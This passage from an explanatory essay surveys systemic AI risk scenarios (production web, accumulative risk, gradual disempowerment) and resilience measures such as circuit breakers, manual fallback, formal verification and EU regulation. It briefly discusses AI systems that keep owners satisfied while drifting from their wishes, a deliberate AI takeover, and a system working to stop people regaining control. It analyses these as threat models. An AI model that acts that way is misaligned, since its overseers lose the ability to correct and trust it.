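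Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. An automated chief executive might consult its board often at first, but the board would find that these meetings made the company slower than its rivals and tell the system to act without them. Each board would approve this change while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. Small losses also compound, so a system that preserves 99.99 per cent of what its owners care about at each of a million steps ends up preserving almost none of it.

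Part of this disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. Christiano considers a system that keeps its owners satisfied while moving further from what they want a standard example. The substantive question is how much a company gains by reducing oversight. Careful companies can probably keep up with less careful ones if checking an AI system's decisions takes a small team a few days, but they may fall behind if it takes a large share of the effort that went into building the system.

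Governments could also intervene. A few of them control most of the world's economic and military power, and honest AI advisers would presumably warn them if competition was about to kill everyone. This is a strong objection to stories in which company boards cannot stop a gradual drift towards extinction. It is weaker against a sudden war, where advisers could be honest but wrong about how the other side would react, and there might be no time to correct their mistakes. Critch's personal estimate of the chance of extinction this century through a gradual race of this kind was 10 per cent or more, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power. The stories are not evidence for either estimate.

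### An accumulation of smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to cope until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

The paper's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and household devices give attackers a way into larger networks. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger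 wars.

This account doesn't require any AI system to seek power. The scenario is only partly an accident, because a deliberate attack triggers it and some of the people involved mean harm. The same attack might have caused only brief disruption in a healthier society. This resembles Perrow's idea that a small fault is more dangerous where there is no slack, but here slack includes public trust and working institutions as well as spare equipment.

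Kasirzadeh considers the objection that people recovered from past collapses, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. Those connections help explain how a crisis could reach everyone, but not why survivors could never rebuild. The hypothesis is therefore a plausible account of a global catastrophe but an incomplete account of a permanent one.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh proposes having separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their findings, and using simulations to refine the theory. But the paper leaves open how to recognise that a society is close to a threshold. Until researchers can answer that question, these bodies may be able to tell that things are getting worse but not whether a collapse is near.

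### Gradual disempowerment

People could permanently lose control without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens.

A state that no longer depends on taxing its citizens' labour has less reason to give them a say in government. Something similar already happens in some countries that rely mainly on oil revenue. AI could also give such a state more influence over what people believe, making it harder for them to organise. Companies that had replaced their staff with AI could lobby for rules that suited automated businesses. Each change would make the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be global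 and permanent, and could even lead to extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it, and that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

Chin classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. In the pathway Chin describes, people lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from outside AI development, for example from policies that guarantee people an income.

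The main objection raised in discussions of the paper, which is much like Christiano's reply to Critch, is that if each AI system reliably does what its owner wants, shareholders will still receive the profits and voters will still be able to ask their AI advisers what is going wrong. Some people might lose nearly all their power to others, but it is hard to see how everyone would lose power without anyone gaining it. A politician could presumably win votes by pointing out that people were starving while machines built more machines. Critics asked for a concrete story in which each step was believable, including the step where rich owners lost control of their wealth.

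Supporters replied that AI systems will mostly serve companies and states, which already serve people less faithfully than they seem to. Many shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing. A person's own wishes also conflict. An AI adviser that respects someone's wish not to think about a problem might help lead them into a situation they would hate.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one researcher said that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve collective problems. In an arms race, more sophisticated diplomats might find a settlement, or they might prevent one by competing to make binding threats. The researcher was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

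The objection refutes the claim that aligned AI would probably leave all of humanity powerless. It is less reassuring for most people, because they would also lose control over the future if a few humans held power permanently. Whether that would count as an existential catastrophe depends on what those few did with their power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people facing a new technology have often organised against it, regulated it or used it in unexpected ways. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, but neither paper explains why resistance would fail everywhere.

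Resistance could also do harm. Customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could similarly disrupt society before the technology arrives. Accounting for human reactions therefore makes these scenarios less predictable, but not necessarily safer.

### Where the accounts disagree

The four accounts give different answers on intent, speed and alignment.

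| Account | Must AI systems seek power? | Is the end sudden? | Would aligning each system be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's automation failure | Yes, for the loss to be permanent | Yes, after a long build-up | Largely |
| Critch's production web | No | It can be slow or fast | No, according to Critch |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | No | Yes, after a long build-up | No, since people also misuse AI |
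| Gradual disempowerment | No | Probably not | No, according to Kulveit and colleagues |

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales makes a similar distinction based on intent. AI systems could actively seize power, or the world could become too complex for people to understand and shape. The Hot Mess study is mild evidence against the first possibility, because a system whose mistakes vary from one attempt to the next would struggle to carry out a long plan against human opposition.

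If AI remains unreliable on long tasks, the slower accounts of losing control may also be less plausible. Companies would have good reason to keep human staff, and a production web could hardly run itself. Both gradual disempowerment and a deliberate takeover need AI that is dependable over long periods, so progress on reliability would make industrial accidents less likely but make it easier to hand over control.

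How suddenly people lose control affects what warning signs they could notice. Christiano's scenario would probably include some alarming failures beforehand. Gradual disempowerment might include none, and records of outages and accidents could even improve as AI replaced less reliable people. Detecting it would require tracking something else, such as how often owners, voters and officials manage to reverse an automated system's decisions.

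People sometimes misunderstand each other about alignment because a system can be aligned with a company but not with the public. An AI system that carries out a firm's plan to weaken regulation is aligned only with the firm. If alignment means serving everyone affected, aligning every system would nearly solve the problem by definition, but people would first have to settle their conflicts of interest.

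With the narrower meaning, the answer depends on whether loyal AI advisers would help rival groups cooperate. Researchers could test this on a small scale by having AI negotiators for several simulated countries try to stop an arms race, then checking whether more capable negotiators reach agreement more often.

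## Resilience and its costs

Careful design, good organisation and alignment research will not prevent every failure, so people also need ways to keep food, power and medicine flowing when a system breaks, and to get it running again.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

A reliable system rarely fails, and a robust one keeps working through faults its designers foresaw. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going, or restore them, after a failure nobody planned for. A hospital with a steady mains supply has reliable power, and a backup generator makes it robust to power cuts. If a flood then ruins the generator, the hospital's resilience depends on whether nurses can ventilate patients by hand and ambulances can take them elsewhere.

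Two systems can have the same total downtime and differ greatly in resilience. Suppose one payment system fails once in ten years, for ten days, and another fails every month, for two hours. Each is down for 240 hours a decade. A shop that can manage for four hours without card payments could manage through every failure of the second system, but a failure of the first would outlast its ability to cope by 236 hours, so the first system is worse to depend on even though it fails far less often.

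### Why firms buy too little resilience

Firms underspend on resilience because, as Manheim argues, they bear only part of the cost of their own failures. Kolt (2024) makes the same point about AI developers. Liability can correct this only up to what a firm is worth, so a company with £5 billion in assets that causes £100 billion of damage can pay for at most 5 per cent of it.

Firms have a reason to prepare for failures that affect only them, since customers may leave for a rival. They have less reason to prepare for a failure that affects every firm, because few customers can leave when the rivals are down too, and a bank that has kept its own systems running still can't send money to banks whose systems are down.

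The market sometimes rewards safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But a car crash is easy to trace to one company's product. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and the market did not reward safety there. A failure among many interacting AI systems would probably be closer to the social media case.

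### Buffers and staged release

Buffers loosen coupling by giving people time to act before a failure reaches them. Examples include drug stocks, batteries and a delay before large payments become final. How well a buffer protects people depends on how long failures last. If outages last at least an hour and their lengths follow a power law with α = 1, a ten-hour battery outlasts 90 per cent of them. A twenty-hour battery outlasts 95 per cent, at about twice the price. The longest few per cent of outages are very expensive to cover, and they matter most for a catastrophe.

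Staged release, which CrowdStrike now uses, helps only if a flaw appears before the last stage. Suppose a company sends an update to 1 per cent of customers at first, 10 per cent after one day, half after two days and everyone after three. A flaw that takes four days to appear will already have reached every customer.

Releasing an update in stages delays it for most customers. If the update repairs a security hole and only 1 per cent of customers receive it on the first day, the other 99 per cent stay exposed. A company may therefore want to skip the stages for its most urgent patches, which are also the ones it has had least time to test.

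### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a process automatically when it passes some limit. American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators added pauses for individual shares and tightened the market-wide limits. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. The market closes for the day if the fall reaches 20 per cent.

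Trading pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for the market to recover on 24 August 2015, although each pause made sense for the share or fund concerned. The index fell about 5 per cent soon after the opening, not enough for a market-wide halt, but staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Arbitrage traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. With some of the shares paused or not yet open, traders couldn't tell what the basket was worth or hedge by selling it, so they held back. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off more pauses. Exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

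The market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered them on four days. Every halt was at the 7 per cent limit, and trading resumed in an orderly way. On three of the four days, the index still closed below the level at which trading had stopped. But the news was bad, and a halt can only give people time to check whether a fall reflects news or a malfunction. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later judged that the halts had worked as intended, and found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell before the limit.

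China's experience suggests that the prospect of a trading halt can cause a rush to sell. In January 2016 its exchanges began pausing trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closing for the day when it fell 7 per cent. Because the limits were so close together, anyone who wanted to sell after the pause had to do it quickly. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

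Operators could put similar limits on AI agents, for example by freezing payments when thousands of agents suddenly start buying the same thing. The main difficulty is that many services, such as hospitals, can't safely close for an afternoon as a stock market can. A limit that protects one company may also make the problem worse for others. In the Iberian blackout, protection systems disconnected generators because of high voltage, which raised the voltage for the rest. A circuit breaker for agents therefore needs testing on the whole system.

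### Diverse suppliers and models

Using different suppliers helps only to the extent that their failures are independent, and different language models make many of the same mistakes. The suppliers also need enough spare capacity to take over when one of them fails. If *n* equal suppliers serve a market and one fails, the load on each of the others rises by a fraction 1/(*n* − 1), which is 100% with two suppliers, 50% with three and 10% with eleven. A hospital's contract with a backup AI supplier may therefore be of little use if every other hospital switches to its own backup at the same time.

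Narayanan and Kapoor want more diversity, including openly released models that anyone can run. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many applications with the same vulnerabilities, like the shared flaws that let worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But a developer can't recall or repair a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if such a system were possible.

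### Manual fallback

When an automated system stops, people can take over if they still have the controls, the staff and the skill. Ukraine had all three in December 2015, when attackers broke into the control systems of three electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Their task would have been much the same if the software had failed by itself. A more modern grid with fewer staff and no manual switches might have taken longer to restore.

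Skills fade without practice, so a fallback that is written down but never rehearsed is doubtful protection. But practicing without automation means losing its benefits for that time. In the pooled trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by about 8 percentage points. If a hospital switched its AI off for one working day in 20 to keep its doctors in practice, its average rate would fall by about 0.4 points. In roughly one patient in 250, doctors would miss growths that they would otherwise have found. Training on simulators avoids these misses but is less realistic.

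Drills can also cause accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started.

Even well-practised staff will usually be slower than the machine. If they can handle only a fifth of the normal work by hand, the organisation has to decide beforehand which fifth to do first, because that decision is much harder to make during an outage. A bank might put wages and payments to food suppliers first.

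### Formal verification

Formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, used to take experts years, so it was rarely done. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project with the company Theorem that greatly reduced the work required.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can't try every possible input. An input of only eight bytes has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing a million a second would take more than 500,000 years. Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into precise statements about every input up to a certain size and proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 123 open-source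 libraries and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the tested programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports. Nobody has to read them all, which would be impossible, because a separate program called Rocq checked them. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had explained the advantage in a 2025 essay, *Prediction*. If a model makes up nonsense while it searches for a proof, the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and proved the repaired versions.

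Google DeepMind's AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging service Signal matches its specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the individual machine instructions and flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to check.

These are large advances, and they are relevant to real accidents. CrowdStrike's software crashed because it read past the end of its data, the kind of error the Anthropic proofs exclude. But those proofs hold for single-threaded programs on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system, whereas CrowdStrike's program ran in the Windows kernel and took in new rules several times a day.

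A proof about one component also leaves several things uncovered:

- **Whether the answer is right.** A program that ignores its input and always prints zero will never crash.
- **Whether the specification is right.** Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. The Mars Polar Lander's software did what its specification required, so a proof would have approved it.
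- **Whether the surroundings behave as assumed.** A proof might show that a payment program responds within a second if its database responds within half a second. It then gives no assurance about a day when the database is slow.
- **What people do with it.** Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

Engineers can prove properties of several components together, which could rule out some of the interactions that Perrow worried about. But someone has to think of an interaction before specifying that it can't happen, and STPA has the same limit. Also, no one knows how to write a complete specification for an AI model that gives medical advice. For now, verification is most useful for the ordinary software around such a model, including the code that limits what an agent can do.

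### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main response to catastrophic risk from AI. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it. Between the two, companies have to build products and organisations have to change how they work.
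2. This takes decades. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged them around it.
3. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because a system has to do well in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with more important ones. Self-driving cars took over two decades.
4. People therefore have time to find failures and correct them, mostly through regulators who already know each industry.
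5. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. Governments should prefer policies that help whether or not the fears are justified.

Resilience fits the last step well, because a working manual fallback is useful whether an outage comes from a misaligned AI system, a bad update or a storm. The essay's own proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Most of these would help people notice and understand failures, but fewer would keep water running during one.

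The claim about slow adoption now looks weaker for software, where AI's share of Google's new code tripled in 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that engineers still review the code and that hospitals and power companies move more slowly. But a hospital that puts off buying an AI tool for ten years can still depend on new AI-written code, because it rents computing from less cautious companies.

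### Failures that leave no time to learn

Resilience depends on people surviving a failure and having time to learn from it. Aviation became safe through crash investigations, which were possible because each crash killed only a tiny fraction of the population. If people could not recover from the first serious failure of an AI system, they would have no chance to build a safer version.

Governments could run out of time to prepare for transformative AI even without a sudden disaster. *Radical Optionality*, published by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that they need years to build the capacity to oversee it, so they can't wait until it exists. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual start doesn't mean the effects will stay gradual.

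This is a strong objection to fixing things only after they fail, but resilience also includes preparation. Food stocks, scattered populations and hand-operated switches help determine whether people survive a failure. They would help much less against an AI system that worked to prevent people from regaining control, and hardly at all against gradual disempowerment, in which no service stops and so there is none to restore.

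Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They still oppose strict limits on access to powerful models, because openly available ones are only months behind the best. They think those months are useful mainly as time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids.

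They also admit that governments have done little of this strengthening. It requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a problem for their case, because a policy that governments rarely carry out may protect people less than a cruder one that they do carry out.

The most important qualification came in July 2026, when Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. That brings the two sides closer, because many people who fear a catastrophe expect such a discontinuity. They still disagree about how likely it is and whether anyone would recognise it early enough to change policy. A government that can't answer the second question has reason to prepare some restrictions in advance,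 even if it never uses them.

### What European rules require

The European Union has the most developed rules on these problems. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must test their continuity plans, report major technology failures and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. They must also keep a register of their technology contracts and the subcontractors behind critical services, and consider whether they rely too heavily on one provider.

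The registers let supervisors see dependence that no single firm can see, similar to the carmakers' reliance on one pigment factory. Supervisors used them to choose the suppliers they now oversee directly. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The law can't create a good alternative supplier where none exists, and an exit plan that takes a year to carry out is little help during an outage.

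The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026. Separate rules for AI that helps keep power, water and traffic systems safe include requirements for human oversight and robustness. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

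In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down. The AI Act instead ties it to the abilities of individual models. As Hacker and colleagues explain, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products built on the model. An older model can therefore lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if as many hospitals still use it.

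The definition takes some account of spread, and the Commission can consider a model's reach as well as its computing power. The voluntary code of practice for developers also mentions compounding effects and harm that is hard to reverse. But the four risks it singles out are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An unplanned interaction among several ordinary models, each safe when tested alone, fits none of them easily.

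Hacker and colleagues propose broadening the assessments to cover interactions and collective harm. A developer would find this hard to do alone because it can't see which other models its customers use. Supervisors could get this information if hospitals, power companies and water suppliers kept the kind of register that banks now keep and named in it the AI models behind each service.
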